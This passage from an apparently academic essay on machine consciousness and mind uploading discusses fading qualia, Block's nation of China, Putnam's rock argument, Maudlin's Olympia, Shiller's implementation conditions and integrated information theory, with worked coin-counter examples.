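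Block's objection is harder to answer. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Andreas Mogensen, 2025) reports that Block thinks it natural to describe Joe as malfunctioning, because Joe's introspective processes are misfiring completely. Chalmers insists that Joe is working as well as anyone, because Joe has the same functional organisation as a healthy person. Block replies that this begs the question. If experience depends partly on biology, a change of material might damage someone's access to her experience without changing her functional organisation.

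The dispute affects how we should think about actual patients, such as people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because they confabulate and reason badly, whereas Joe's conversation is perfectly sensible. But that conversation is part of the organisation Joe shares with a healthy person, so it would be just as sensible if he had lost touch with his experience.

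A functionalist could drop the claim that Joe is healthy and argue by induction. In every familiar case, conscious beings who reason well can judge their own experiences fairly accurately, so Joe probably can too. Block's supporters will point out that all those beings had brains made of neurons. The functionalist can answer that we readily apply the generalisation across many other physical differences, including the constant turnover of molecules in a single brain, and that nobody has explained why silicon should be the exception. That makes premise 6 reasonable to believe, but someone who already suspects that silicon is the exception has little reason to change her mind, because she distrusts what Robot says about its experience, and Joe says the same things for the same functional reasons. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer basis, though he finds Joe's situation intuitively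 bizarre and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

There is also some doubt about how well healthy people know their own experiences. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Mogensen points out that people need not be able to report this activity, so on Lamme's theory introspection could fail to match experience without any malfunction. In their *Introduction* to a volume on Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar quote Block's discussion of a patient known as GK. When objects appear on both sides, GK denies seeing the one on the left. Yet when that object is a face, an area of his brain that responds to faces is almost as active as when he reports seeing one. Block suggests that GK might be having an experience of a face that he cannot know about. The example is suggestive, but GK has a brain injury, and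 the activity in the face area may not be enough for experience.

### A change of experience and an experience of change

The dancing argument depends on a more specific claim about introspection, that a person can notice large changes in her experience. To notice a change, she has to compare her present experience with her memory of an earlier one. Someone can have two different experiences in succession without experiencing the difference between them. After the switch, the subject's memory and powers of comparison receive the same signals as before, so she judges that nothing has changed, whatever has happened to her qualia.

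Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection. He thinks it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input as before. One reader of his post defended Chalmers, pointing out that Chalmers never called unnoticed dancing qualia contradictory, only much less plausible than the alternative.

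A functionalist can add that we rely on the same principle in everyday life. We are confident that our colour experience did not flip a minute ago mainly because we would have noticed. This counts against Schwitzgebel's objection but does not clearly defeat it, since someone could think that ordinary neurons keep experience stable and that a switch to silicon would not.

The objection is weaker against the fading argument, because Joe doesn't have to compare two moments. He is wrong about his present experience while he is having it. In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing argument much more convincing, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now ranks the fading argument higher.

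### Sharp breaks and vague boundaries

Some critics compare the fading argument to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so even a single grain would have to be a heap. Chalmers denies that he reasons this way. He takes seriously the possibility that experience fades by degrees, and rejects it only because Joe would then be systematically wrong about his own experience.

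One could instead accept a sharp break and try to make it less mysterious. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), whose proposal Mogensen discusses, consider a measure H of how vivid someone's experience is, and a number L that corresponds to how many of her neurons are active. They suppose that H changes over time according to the equation:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

H settles at a stable level where the right-hand side is zero. This level is 1 when L is 0 and drops to about 0.71 as L falls to −1/4. If L falls any further, the only level left is 0. Losing one more neuron could therefore extinguish an experience that was still fairly vivid, even though the underlying law is continuous.

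Chalmers anticipated this sort of reply in a footnote. He argues that even in systems very sensitive to small changes, quantities pass through intermediate values, so some of the systems or moments in between would have faded experiences. Mogensen makes much the same point about the equation, since H still has to move continuously from 0.71 to 0. He also objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that experience follows the equation.

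Mogensen's own solution relies on vagueness. Suppose that a vivid experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, though there is certainly no bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it might be indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, though he certainly has no dimmer one. If so, Joe never determinately has an experience that he is wrong about. We also cannot truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience.

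Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, so they have to accept that one neuron makes the difference. Mogensen offers them another comparison. He writes out a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing fades until it is gone, but as long as any sentence remains, it describes the socks as bright yellow. Perhaps the physical basis of experience can also decay without making the experienced colours any paler.

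To make his proposal work, Mogensen has to assume that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Otherwise, surgeons could replace all the neurons for vision first and leave the rest alone. Joe would then have normal hearing and a normal headache but no visual experience, and he would not notice that he was blind. Chalmers accepts this kind of holism, with some caveats, so he can't easily object. Those who reject it because they agree with Lamme about local activity already have a reason to doubt premise 6.

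A functionalist can reply that there are no borderline cases of experience. Either there is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't, and a middle condition is hard to imagine. Chalmers shares this intuition. Mogensen answers that consciousness evolved gradually from single-celled ancestors, and that anyone who thinks experience is brain activity should expect it to have vague boundaries, because it is vague what counts as brain activity. His answer shows that a biological theory can avoid both of the outcomes that Chalmers finds incredible, though it doesn't show that Joe's condition is indeterminate. The argument then depends on whether indeterminate experience is harder to believe in than conscious silicon.

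### A billion people with radios

Opponents of functionalism also have intuitions about particular systems. Block's 1978 paper "Troubles with Functionalism", which Pautz and Stoljar quote at length, describes a case similar to his army but more famous. In this thought experiment, the government of China gives a billion people two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body. Satellites display letters that everyone can see. For about an hour, the whole system is functionally equivalent to one person.

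Block thinks this system might have beliefs and intelligence, which he is willing to explain by computation and causal role, but that we should regard it as having no experience. He appeals to our intuition that it has none, and argues that we are justified in rejecting functionalism about experience if we have no reason to disregard that intuition.

Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. He also extends the fading argument to the population by replacing neurons with people instead of chips. These could be tiny people, or people of normal size with radio links to the body. If the final system has no experience, then some intermediate system is conscious but badly wrong about its experience. The people could also take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of the states of the parts they handle, until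 one person was doing all the work. Chalmers accepts that the resulting system of marks on paper would have experiences if it preserved the causal organisation, although the person doing the writing would not share them.

Many readers will think this counts against the argument. If premise 6 leads to a headache in a filing system, perhaps rational beings can be wrong about their experiences. Chalmers is right that intuition is a poor guide to which physical systems are conscious, but his argument relies on our finding Joe's error implausible. It is not obvious that we should trust that judgement more than Block's.

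Block's nation of China example is weak evidence against the medium claim. Block denies that the nation has experience because its functional states have an extremely odd physical basis. When he discusses Commander Data, an android with silicon circuits who matches us in the respects common-sense psychology describes, he concludes only that we have no rational ground for believing either that Data is conscious or that he isn't.

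Illusionists offer another reply to Block. *Susan Blackmore's illusionism* (2022), a post on the blog *SelfAwarePatterns*, distinguishes strong from weak illusionism. Strong illusionists, such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, generally deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, by which they mean something intrinsic, private and indescribable over and above what the mind does. Weak illusionists think that consciousness exists but isn't what it seems to be. A strong illusionist can tell Block that the nation of China lacks nothing that we have. On this view, we judge that we have private, indescribable qualities because of how our brains represent their own activity, and the nation would make the same judgement for the same reason. Joe's case is no longer puzzling either, because his judgements about his experience stay the same and he never had any phenomenal consciousness that could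 fade.

The reply is consistent, but it creates a problem for people who want to use it to defend uploading. If "something it is like" refers to the qualities that strong illusionists reject, they think there is nothing it is like to be anyone. If it refers to whatever makes us judge that we have such qualities, an upload could easily have that, but someone who hoped to go on feeling the sun on her face might want more than the judgement that she felt it. A weak illusionist can say that her experience would be real, but then has to explain what makes it real, and Block can ask whether the nation of China has that too.

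### Aliens and imitations

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober give a more recent argument against confining consciousness to our own biology. Their argument doesn't require anyone to duplicate a brain. It starts from the thought that we should not assume we have a specially favoured place in the universe. Suppose that other species exist whose behaviour is as sophisticated as ours. If we were conscious and none of them were, we would be inexplicably lucky. They conclude that we should assume by default that these species are conscious.

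In a further draft, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel turn this thought into an argument about media:

1. The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of those made of substantially different materials are conscious.

Pober and Schwitzgebel conclude that consciousness is possible in substantially different media. They base the first premise on cosmology, the second on what astrobiology and biochemistry suggest about the materials life could use, and the third on the Copernican principle. Critics such as Rosa Cao and Block emphasise that humanlike consciousness might need our particular biology. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that this concern is too narrow, because an alien's experiences might be very different from ours.

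A sceptic could reply that it is no surprise that we are conscious, since only conscious beings can discover that they are. Similarly, someone who wins a lottery shouldn't infer that most tickets win. But we know that most lottery tickets lose, and the sceptic has given no independent reason to think that most clever species lack consciousness.

A bigger limitation for uploading is that the aliens, like Putnam's octopus, are presumably alive. Someone who thinks only living things are conscious can accept the whole argument and add that life can be based on different chemistries. The argument also does not favour functional organisation over other features the aliens might share.

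Schwitzgebel and Pober also argue that the Copernican default does not apply to systems designed to mimic the superficial features that we associate with consciousness. In the blog post *New in Draft* (2024), Schwitzgebel includes current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude among these mimics. Consciousness may well be the best explanation when an alien talks about its feelings, but when a machine built to imitate human talk does so, the imitation explains its words whether or not it has any experience.

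This argument supports caution about such machines but doesn't prove that they lack experience. In slides on the two arguments, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) state that neither applies to artificial intelligence that isn't based on mimicry, and that mimics that began to evolve independently of what they imitate would be an intermediate case. A whole brain emulation wouldn't fit neatly into either category. It would talk like a particular person, but it would be more than a superficial mimic because its engineers had copied the processes that produced her speech. If they instead trained a program on her letters and recordings until it sounded like her, the mimicry argument would fully apply.

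## When a physical system really has a given organisation

A table of states and rules is abstract, so before we can say that a brain or a computer has the organisation the table describes, we need a rule for pairing physical states with the table's entries. Philosophers say that a physical system implements an abstract organisation when it really has that organisation. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons assumes that we already know when two systems have the same organisation. But if the pairing rule is too loose, every physical system has every organisation, and the sufficiency claim then implies that every pebble has a subjective point of view.

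### A rock that runs a program

Putnam had turned against functionalism by the time he published *Representation and Reality* (1988). In an appendix, he offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton has a limited number of states. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers goes through the proof using Putnam's own example, a machine with no inputs and two states, A and B, each of which always leads to the other.

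Consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ cover all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ all those in the second, and so on up to s₇. Since no exact state recurs, these groups don't overlap. We can now define two broader states of the rock:

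a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, narrow state | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Rock, broad state | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If we pair a with A and b with B, the rock does what the machine does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, including a vast one that describes someone's brain activity during an afternoon. We list the states the automaton would go through, match them to successive stages of the rock, and group together the stages matched to the same state. Anyone who thinks implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind must then attribute minds to rocks or change their view.

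Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that a and b are collections of unrelated conditions rather than real states of the rock. If having a mind is an objective matter, this objection needs an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he doubts that there is one that could support it. The definitions of a and b also stay the same over time. The clock times only help us pick out which exact conditions belong to a, and the rock would count as being in a whenever it was in one of them.

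Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a shorter argument. He argued that computation isn't intrinsic to physics, because a physical process counts as a computation only when someone interprets it as one. His example was that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. If he is right, computation depends on an interpreter in a way that the pain of a toothache does not.

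### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers replies that a system implements an automaton only if its transitions would also hold in other circumstances. If A leads to B in the automaton's table, a system in the state paired with A must be one that would always go into the state paired with B, however it got there.

The rock fails this test in two ways. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into exact states that are in neither a nor b. Second, suppose the automaton also has states C and D, which don't come up in this run, and a rule that C leads to D. Putnam's method pairs nothing with C, so nothing about the rock makes it true that C would lead to D. The rock matches only a trace, the record of a single run. A videotape of Chalmers's life would also go through the right sequence, but it couldn't respond to anything new.

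Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument by supposing that the system contains a clock, which runs through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. With the dial at 1, we pair the clock's states with one run of the automaton. If that run misses a state, we pair the missed state with the start of the clock's series when the dial is at 2, and continue until every state of the automaton is paired. All the required transitions would now hold, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each starting state leads along a single path that ends in a loop.

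When a machine takes inputs, its next state can depend on which input it gets. Suppose the two-state machine has a button and changes state only if someone presses it. A rock with a clock in it goes from s₁ to s₂ whether or not anyone presses the button. If s₁ counts as A, then s₂ has to count as B if someone pressed the button and as A if nobody did. It can't count as both, so this rock does not implement the machine.

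Putnam accepted that his result did not extend to automata with inputs and outputs. He claimed instead that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them, which would reduce functionalism to behaviourism. Chalmers finds that a version of this is true if the system has a dial and records all its inputs, because the record leaves it in a different state after each series of inputs. In his example, one machine outputs "zero" for every number, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs "zero" anyway. The first machine implements the second if it has a dial and records its inputs.

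To avoid this result, Chalmers turns to combinatorial state automata, whose states are lists [S¹, …, Sⁿ] that give the state of each of n parts. Each part has its own rule for how its next state depends on the parts and the inputs. The network of three threshold units is a simple example. In a physical system that implements such an automaton, each part must correspond to a separate region, and the rules must hold for every combination of the parts' states. To implement the network, a rock would need three separate regions that behave as all eight rows of the network's table require. Putnam's method covers only the combinations that actually occur. If one region were in its 12:01 state while another was in its 12:05 state, we would have no reason to expect the third to respond as the table requires. A brain has billions of parts, so the chance that a rock shares its organisation is negligible.

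A system could still meet Chalmers's definition trivially if each of its parts recorded the previous state of every part. But with three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after 100 steps. A system that imitated a brain this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. Chalmers thinks that even if such a system could exist, it should not count as an implementation. He admits that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it, perhaps that a uniform mechanism produces each transition, but he doesn't know how to state the condition exactly.

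His account seems to me to answer Searle's charge that what a system computes depends on the observer. An observer can choose which of a wall's many simple organisations to describe, but the wall does not have the organisation of WordStar unless its parts depend on one another in the right way. A single system might still have several complex organisations at once. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow this, and that one system might therefore have several different minds if implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. Chalmers would also expect a computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs to have two minds, and suggests that a mind belongs to a system under a particular organisation and not to the system alone.

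Critics have also questioned whether unrealised possibilities should matter at all. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of a program as it runs. Chalmers can agree, since he thinks a trace is not enough. But if what someone feels during a run depends only on what happens in that run, it is hard to see what the trace leaves out.

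### Machinery that never moves

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, illustrated this difficulty with a story about two machines. The first, Klara, is a clockwork Turing machine, which reads and changes symbols on a tape one place at a time according to a table of rules. Her tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape gives Klara a toothache.

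Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara will visit them. If she will visit one twice, he puts a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. A simple arm that moves from left to right, filling some troughs and draining others, can then make all the changes that Klara would have made. But the arm isn't computing anything interesting, because it would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs.

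To build the second machine, Olympia, Maudlin adds a float at each trough and chains each float to a copy of Klara. A block of wood in the copy's gears holds it still at the step Klara would have reached. If a trough is full when it should be empty, or empty when it should be full, the float moves and pulls out the block. The arm then stops and the copy takes over. Olympia would therefore process any tape correctly, and counts as running Klara's program. But on the original tape, none of the floats move and all the copies stand idle.

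Finally, Maudlin hangs a piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing. If a float released a copy now, it would jam at once. Olympia no longer runs the program, so a computational theory gives no reason to expect a toothache, although the arm and the water move exactly as they did before. Maudlin concludes that the following claims can't all be true:

1. Any system that runs the right program on the right tape has the experience.
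2. A system has the experience only if it is performing a non-trivial computation.
3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period, so adding an object that does nothing makes no difference.

Maudlin keeps the third and rejects the view that running a program is enough for consciousness. Some say that the metal changes Olympia's activity by changing what she would have done. He replies with a game of pinball. If we remove some pins that the ball never goes near, we change where other shots would have gone, but this shot is exactly the same. He has no objection to strange materials, and for all he has shown, a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious.

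Several philosophers have replied that Olympia isn't really computing. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), a computation's input must be an active cause of it, and the water in the troughs doesn't cause the arm to move. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, thinks that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues that computing depends entirely on changes in the material that does it, so idle extra structure is not required. Chalmers's structured states also support this reply, since a single moving arm is very different from billions of parts acting on one another.

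A smaller version of the story avoids these replies. Maudlin imagines recording every firing in someone's brain during two periods. Between them, a synapse that played no part in either period is cut, but the two recordings match exactly. We could do something similar in the three-unit network by jamming B in the off position while activity passes back and forth between A and C. Two of the eight rows in the table would then be false, but the sequence of activity would be the same.

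A functionalist can answer that the sufficiency claim doesn't make every dependency necessary. The brain with the cut synapse has a slightly different organisation, which may also be enough. But a surgeon could keep cutting idle connections until only those that carry signals in this period remain. Someone who thinks the patient's experience fades as the connections are cut must explain how it could fade while everything that happens in her brain stays the same. Chalmers thought it incredible that Joe's experience could fade while his organisation stayed the same, and fading seems about as hard to believe in the patient's case.

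The best response is probably that experience depends on the connections at work at the time. This still excludes the rock, whose seven stages do not come from parts acting on one another in the right pattern. However, it abandons the idea that a table of everything the system would do defines the relevant organisation. It also makes silent neurons hard to account for, because a neuron that would have inhibited its neighbours may matter by not firing. Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument in a footnote and says it deserves a treatment of its own.

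### What may count as a part

Even if we know which dependencies matter, we still have to decide which parts and states they hold between. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, uses "carving" to mean a way of dividing a system into parts and assigning states to them. On the most liberal view, a system has an organisation if the description of that organisation is true under at least one carving. Shiller thinks this view is far too generous.

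The Number Mapper is a hypothetical computer that stores the state of a brain as a single enormous number. At each step, it looks up this number and another for the current sensory input in a table to find the number for the next state. We could count a given neuron as firing whenever the stored number is on a particular, immensely long list. If we define every neuron's state this way, the computer has the organisation of a brain. The Brain Pointer, also hypothetical, is a wall of frozen brains, one for every state a brain can be in, with an arrow that moves from one to the next. If "the brain" means whichever brain the arrow points at, it changes just as a living brain would, although each brain on the wall stays frozen.

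Chalmers's rule about separate regions excludes the Number Mapper, because all its supposed neurons share one number. Shiller considers excluding the Brain Pointer by requiring that the material in one part not depend on the states of the others. He draws the general lesson that parts need integrity, which means roughly that they must be unified independently of the roles we give them.

Ordinary computers may lack integrity even when they run a faithful model of a brain. Neurons act directly on their neighbours, but the stored values in a simulated network don't act on each other. A processor has to fetch them, change them and put them back. A neuron also remains more or less the same cell throughout a person's life, whereas a computer may store the same value in different places from one run to the next. A computer's memory cells all look alike, so we can tell which ones belong to a simulated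 neuron only by tracing how the program uses them.

Shiller uses an imaginary machine, the Brain Transducer, to test two of these conditions: that parts should produce their own changes and that they should keep the same material. The machine takes in a frozen brain, works out what state it would have been in a moment later, and builds a new frozen brain in that state from fresh atoms. The new brain then goes back into the machine. Shiller's intuition is that the series of brains has no experience, and he points out that a computer running a neural network produces new values from old ones in a rather similar way.

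Shiller doesn't claim to have shown that computers can't be conscious. He is ambivalent about many of the conditions and recognises that some similar ones might exclude human brains. We couldn't use any ordinary test to find out which conditions are correct, because a system that violated them could behave and talk exactly like one that met them. The conditions also have some peculiar consequences. Shiller suggests that encrypting the numbers in the part of a simulated brain that handles pain might make it less likely to feel pain, although the brain would still complain of it. Anyone who found Joe's mistakes about his own experience incredible should find this incredible too.

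If some of Shiller's conditions are right, though, the medium claim could be true of one machine and false of another that runs the same program. Engineers could reserve fixed regions of memory for particular parts of a network, or build chips that store each connection's strength where they use it. Shiller's *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* uses "enbrainment" for the degree to which dedicated hardware carries out the main parts of an algorithm. The case that an upload has the organisation of a brain would be stronger if it ran on brain-like hardware of this kind than if it ran on an ordinary computer.

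### Storms and calculators

Searle had another objection, which doesn't depend on the wall. A simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, so why should a simulation of a mind produce a mind? The usual reply is that a simulated calculator really does add. If I type 7 + 5 into a calculator program on my phone, I get 12, and nobody thinks the answer is merely simulated.

The examples differ because adding depends only on how a system's states are organised, whereas making people wet depends on water. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012), Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if a system keeps it through any change that preserves the system's causal organisation. Digestion isn't one, since it requires particular chemicals. If consciousness is an organisational invariant, as his argument about replacing neurons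 was meant to show, calling a computer with a brain's organisation a simulation would not make it any less conscious.

*The causal topography of cognition* (Harnad, 2012) argues that consciousness is like a storm, in that simulating it doesn't produce it. A simulated furnace can't heat a real house, and Harnad thinks we are tempted to treat minds differently only because nobody but the subject can observe a feeling. But heat having to be physical doesn't show that feelings are like heat. A post on the blog Conscious Entities (2014) says more neutrally that a simulation reproduces the relevant features of a thing and leaves out the rest. A simulated walk through Paris can give us the right route, but it doesn't take us to Paris, which matters if we wanted to visit. We don't know which features are relevant to consciousness, so we can't assume that a computer can reproduce them.

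If someone's experience couldn't change while her organisation stayed exactly the same, consciousness resembles addition, but if changing the material alone could remove her experience, it resembles wetness. We can't tell which is true from her own reports, so we have to rely on arguments such as the one about fading qualia, which gives limited support to the comparison with addition, and on whatever we can learn from biology about why brains are conscious.

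### Neurons in a digital computer

The comparison with a calculator also assumes that a computer simulating a brain has the brain's organisation. Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman question this in *The (Lack of) Mental Life of Some Machines* (2012). They argue that a formal structure must fit the physical system said to have it, and that the system itself must determine the fit, because a machine's mental life can't depend on an outside observer. They analyse a digital computer simulating a network of neurons and find that the two correspond only partly. In their view, the computer lacks some essential properties of real neural systems and some basic properties of experience.

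A computer's states may not match those of the network it simulates. Suppose one processor updates a million simulated neurons in turn. Halfway through a round, half of the stored values belong to the next moment of the simulation and half to the previous one, a combination that may match no state of the original network. The match is perfect if we look at the computer only when it has finished a round, but it then depends on our choice of when to look.

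A functionalist can reply that this choice isn't arbitrary, since the program itself marks the end of each round. For computers that move their data around, Chalmers suggests a two-stage account, in which the computer implements a complicated automaton of its actual parts, and this automaton has a precise mathematical relation to the simpler automaton. This shows that the correspondence is objective, but doesn't answer Shiller's doubt about whether it is close enough for consciousness. A machine with a separate physical unit for each neuron would avoid much of the problem.

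In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the more sweeping claim that symbolic computation isn't an intrinsic physical process. In his view, physical quantities vary continuously, and symbols exist only once an experiencing agent, a "mapmaker", has divided the continuum into a finite set of meaningful states. If so, computation can't produce consciousness, because it requires a conscious agent to exist first. A computer could simulate experience but not instantiate it. Lerchner doesn't restrict consciousness to living things, but he thinks that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution, not the program it ran.

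Some of the replies miss this last point. *Computation Enables Action*, for example, argues that it is absurd to call machine consciousness impossible, since there is nothing magical about biological brains, but Lerchner can agree that brains are not magical.

A better reply starts from Chalmers's theory of implementation. A system's functional organisation is the way its states depend on one another, and in a computer the circuit determines this. People decide that a pattern of voltages stands for the letter Q, and without them it would stand for nothing, but what a state stands for is not part of the functional organisation. A transistor responds in one way to voltages above a certain range and in another way to voltages below it, whether or not anyone has labelled them 1 and 0. Similarly, neurons fired or stayed silent for hundreds of millions of years before anybody described them. Lerchner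 could accept all this and still deny that such an organisation is enough for experience, but he would then need a reason other than the absence of a mapmaker.

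## Integrated information theory: network mathematics without substrate independence

Shiller's conditions leave open which causal relations inside a machine matter for consciousness. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives an exact answer. According to IIT, having a subjective point of view is a mathematical property of a network of physical parts. Tononi and his colleagues think an ordinary computer could simulate someone's brain, perhaps down to the neurons, without having her experiences. If so, simulating her brain would not be enough to upload her point of view, even though computers can reproduce mathematics.

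### From experience to cause and effect

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version of the theory. They start from the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having an experience of doubting. They then list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and call them axioms:

- Intrinsicality: an experience exists for the subject who has it.
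- Information: it is specific, so that someone sees this white wall and not just something or other.
- Integration: it is a single whole. Nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right half.
- Exclusion: it is definite. It includes the scene in front of her but not the wall behind her head.
- Composition: it has a structure, such as a body lying on a bed in a room.

Integrated information theorists look for a physical property to match each axiom. They assume that to exist physically is to have cause-effect power, the ability both to be affected and to have effects. A conscious system must have this power over itself. It must also specify a particular cause and effect, and do so as a whole, as a definite set of units, and through the smaller groups of units within it.

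Albantakis and colleagues call this step an inference to a good explanation, and it is less secure than the axioms. Someone can agree that her experience of a room is a single whole and still doubt that its physical basis must be a network with feedback. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) makes this objection, and much of the case against conscious software depends on the answer to it.

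### Two coin counters

A hypothetical tollbooth opens its gate after every eighth coin. Its counter has three units, A, B and C, which are on (1) or off (0) and change only when a coin drops. An engineer could build this counter in at least two ways.

In the one-way counter, A changes state with every coin. B changes if A was on, and C changes if A and B were both on. A therefore affects B and C, and B affects C, but C never affects A or B.

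In the looped counter, B copies A's previous state and C copies B's. A takes on the opposite of C's previous state, unless A was on and B was off, in which case A copies C's.

| Coins so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way (A B C) | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 | 000 |
| Looped (A B C) | 000 | 100 | 010 | 101 | 110 | 111 | 011 | 001 | 000 |

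Both counters go through all eight states and open the gate when every unit is off again. No driver could tell them apart.

To measure integration, we cut the connections from one part of a system to another and put random noise in their place. Let p be the probability that the present state leads to the expected next state, and q the same probability after the cut. The loss is:

φ = p × log₂(p / q)

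Suppose one coin has dropped and a second is going through. In the looped counter, B is certain to come on. If we cut the connection from A to B, B comes on only half the time, so p is 1, q is ½ and the loss is 1. Any other way of dividing this counter also produces a loss. In the one-way counter, no connections run from C to A or B, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and the loss is log₂ 1, or zero.

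IIT includes a parallel calculation for causes. A system's integrated information, written φₛ, is roughly what it loses under the least damaging cut. φₛ is above zero for the looped counter and zero for the one-way counter.

A system with positive φₛ may also have a cause-effect structure. To find it, we take every group of units in the system and work out which earlier and later states of the system the group specifies. Each link between a cause and an effect is called a distinction, and distinctions that overlap on the same units in the same states are connected by relations. Every distinction and relation has its own φ value, and the sum of these values is Φ ("big phi"). According to IIT, an experience is identical to such a structure. How the structure is put together determines what the experience is like, and Φ measures how much consciousness there is.

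The 2023 version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives results for three counters of this kind. Two have loops and a φₛ of 2, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. The third is one-way, so its φₛ is zero and, according to the theory, the counter as a whole has no experience. Each of its three units forms a separate tiny system with a low Φ.

### Only the maximum counts

Many overlapping sets of units in a brain have some integrated information. If all of them were conscious, every brain would contain many subjects. IIT avoids this with a rule, based on the exclusion axiom, that only the set with the highest φₛ among overlapping sets is conscious. In one six-unit network in the 2023 paper, the whole has a φₛ of 0.15 but four of its units have 0.27 by themselves, so those four form a subject rather than the whole network. Albantakis and colleagues suspect that the corresponding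 set in a human brain lies mainly towards the back of the cortex.

Under this rule, if someone rewired the other two units so that the whole network's φₛ rose above 0.27, the original four would stop being a subject in their own right, even if nothing had changed among them. The sufficiency claim would therefore need a qualification, because a network with the right organisation would not be a subject if it belonged to something more integrated.

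In IIT, being inactive is also different from being unable to act. In the 2023 paper, a five-unit network has a Φ of 22.26, and switching one unit off lowers this somewhat. Fixing that unit in the off position leaves the activity looking the same, but Φ falls to 3.35 because the unit no longer belongs to the system. IIT thus contradicts Maudlin's claim that adding an inactive object cannot change an experience. Anyone who finds his pinball example convincing will count this against the theory, though IIT does explain how silent neurons could matter.

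The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, objects that the theory makes thermostats and photodiodes very slightly conscious, which Tononi accepts. Aaronson's more serious worry is that some simple devices would be more conscious than people. The 2023 paper's figures show how strongly Φ depends on wiring. Six units in a ring have a Φ of 7.65, while six similar units in a certain lattice have 11,452. Intuition, which suggests that the lattice has little inner life, is no better a guide here than it was with Block's nation of China.

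### A computer that simulates four logic gates

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a very small case of simulation by comparing simple networks with a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out in order. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) describes one of these comparisons. The target, PQRS, has four logic gates. The computer that simulates it has 117 and does everything PQRS does.

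PQRS is a single system with φₛ above zero, and its cause-effect structure has many distinctions and relations. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero. Some parts of it, such as the memory registers and the clock, have positive values, but their structures are trivial and would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

The coin counters help explain how a machine with 117 gates can be less integrated than one with four. If one part of a machine, such as a clock, drives the rest and receives nothing back, a cut that blocks only signals returning to that part changes nothing, so the whole machine scores zero. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) suspect that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many tiny systems with little integrated information, because each digital component has few inputs and outputs.

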